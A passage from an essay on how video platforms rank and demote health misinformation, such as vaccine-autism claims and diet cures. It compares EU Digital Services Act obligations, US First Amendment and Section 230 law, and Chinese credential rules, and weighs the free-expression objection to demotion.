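A platform could give each health body one vote. If the CDC and the WHO disagreed, m would be 0.5 for both "vaccines do not cause autism" and "studies haven't ruled it out". At λ = 0.3, videos making these claims would each lose 0.15 points, so their order wouldn't change.

When health authorities disagree, a platform should ask why. British and American advice on mammograms differs mainly because the two countries weigh the benefits and harms of screening differently, and a video can reasonably follow either. In the dispute over vaccines and autism, the CDC changed its position on a politician's instructions, without new evidence of a link, while bodies that did their own reviews of the research agreed with one another. A platform can check these facts without settling the medical question itself. On that basis, it should keep treating "vaccines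 cause autism" as misleading, including in the United States.

The claim that studies haven't ruled out a link is harder to judge, because a video can quote the CDC accurately and still leave a parent believing something the best evidence contradicts. The platform should demote the video when its creator presents the claim as a reason not to vaccinate, but not when a journalist reports that the CDC changed its page. A label could give both the CDC's position and the WHO's finding. Labelling the video just "false" would confuse anyone who then looked at the CDC's site.

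This approach means overruling a government's health agency, and the company could be wrong next time. It should therefore publish in advance which bodies it consults and what would make it stop relying on one. If it chooses its experts after a dispute begins, it will appear to have picked them to support a decision it had already made.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms manage risk and mostly leaves the medical judgement to them. Four of its articles bear directly on ranking:

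- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria that determine what they recommend, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them.
- Article 34 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These include negative effects on public health and on people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider recommender design.
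- Article 35 requires those platforms to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender. They must also consider the effect on fundamental rights such as free expression.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

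Under the Act, misleading health content is illegal only if it breaks another EU or national law, such as a ban on selling an unapproved medicine. A man who sincerely says that a diet healed his slipped disc usually breaks no law. A platform may still have to consider the effects of recommending such videos to millions of people, but it can respond by limiting repetition or adding better information. If it demotes a video for breaking its rules, it must give the creator a statement of reasons under Article 17 and access to an internal complaint process under Article 20.

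Article 38 lets people choose a feed without profiling, but it doesn't guarantee better health advice, because a feed of popular or recent posts can include plenty of false cures. Platforms also have to preserve that choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the default feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has concentrated on design. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender, and a year later it widened its investigation to cover X's move to a system based on its AI model, Grok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and a highly personalised recommender, broke the Act. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission also took the preliminary view that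 TikTok had done too little about repetitive videos. TikTok can respond before the Commission decides, and a final finding against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. These cases concern compulsive use, repetition and other risks, and the Commission hasn't used them to decide which health claims are true.

### The United States

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most speech, including much that is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that speech loses this protection just because it is false. The government can still act against fraud and deceptive advertising, so it can stop an influencer from using false claims to sell a supplement much more easily than it can stop the same person from recommending a diet without profiting from it.

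The First Amendment restricts the government, not companies, so YouTube is free to demote a video that the government couldn't ban. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also described selecting and ordering other people's posts as expressive activity that the Constitution can protect. It did not decide whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. A platform that demotes false cures may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranks only by predicted engagement.

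Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and good-faith moderation. Courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit to proceed against TikTok for recommending a dangerous challenge to a child, reasoning that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

The law is also unclear on how far officials may press companies to moderate content. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and didn't decide whether the removals violated free speech. Officials may persuade platforms but not coerce them, and the line between the two is hard to draw. The ban on coercion also applies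 to the present administration, which can't simply order platforms to adopt the CDC's new position on autism.

### China

Chinese rules focus more on who is speaking. Regulations on user accounts, in force since August 2022, require platforms to verify the professional qualifications of accounts that produce medical content and to mark those accounts. In an August 2025 notice on medical education by independent creators, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Health Commission and two other agencies told platforms to check and display creators' credentials and to act against advertising disguised as health education. Separate rules on online diagnosis allow only licensed institutions and doctors to treat patients, and not for a first visit.

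A check of this kind would stop many of the nutrition influencers in Shine and Minehan's study, most of whom had no qualifications the researchers could verify. It would also exclude knowledgeable patients if platforms applied it to personal stories, and it wouldn't catch a qualified doctor who makes poorly supported claims.

Credentials offer little protection when officials dislike what a doctor says. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness. He had misidentified the virus, but the danger was real. The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March, after he died of COVID-19.

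Chinese law also regulates ranking itself. Since March 2022, it has required recommender services to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, a requirement similar to Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

### The free-expression objection

Critics of demotion object that it lets a few companies, or the officials they defer to, decide which medical opinions people hear. The CDC dispute strengthens this objection. Requiring platforms to follow the health authority seemed like deferring to science, but in the United States it now steers them towards a politician's view. Demotion can also be harder to contest than removal, because a creator whose view count falls may not know whether the platform demoted their posts or people lost interest.

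The usual reply is that ranking always involves a choice, because a feed can show only a few of the thousands of videos available and any rule for picking them will leave out the rest. Ranking by engagement can bury a physiotherapist's calm video about back pain, and ranking by date favours people who post constantly. A creator's right to publish need not include a right to be recommended.

This reply shows that a feed without demotion isn't neutral, but it doesn't establish who should make the choice. The same reasoning would excuse a company that demoted accurate criticism of a vaccine maker as readily as one that demoted a false cure. The objection is also incomplete because it doesn't specify which ranking to use instead, and it focuses more on the person who posts a video than on the person who might act on it.

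The objection is strongest against removing videos and against any system that treats one agency's judgment as final. It is weaker against a platform that demotes a video for published reasons, consults several bodies and lets the creator appeal. Appeals mainly protect creators, though, because viewers rarely know which videos the ranking left out.
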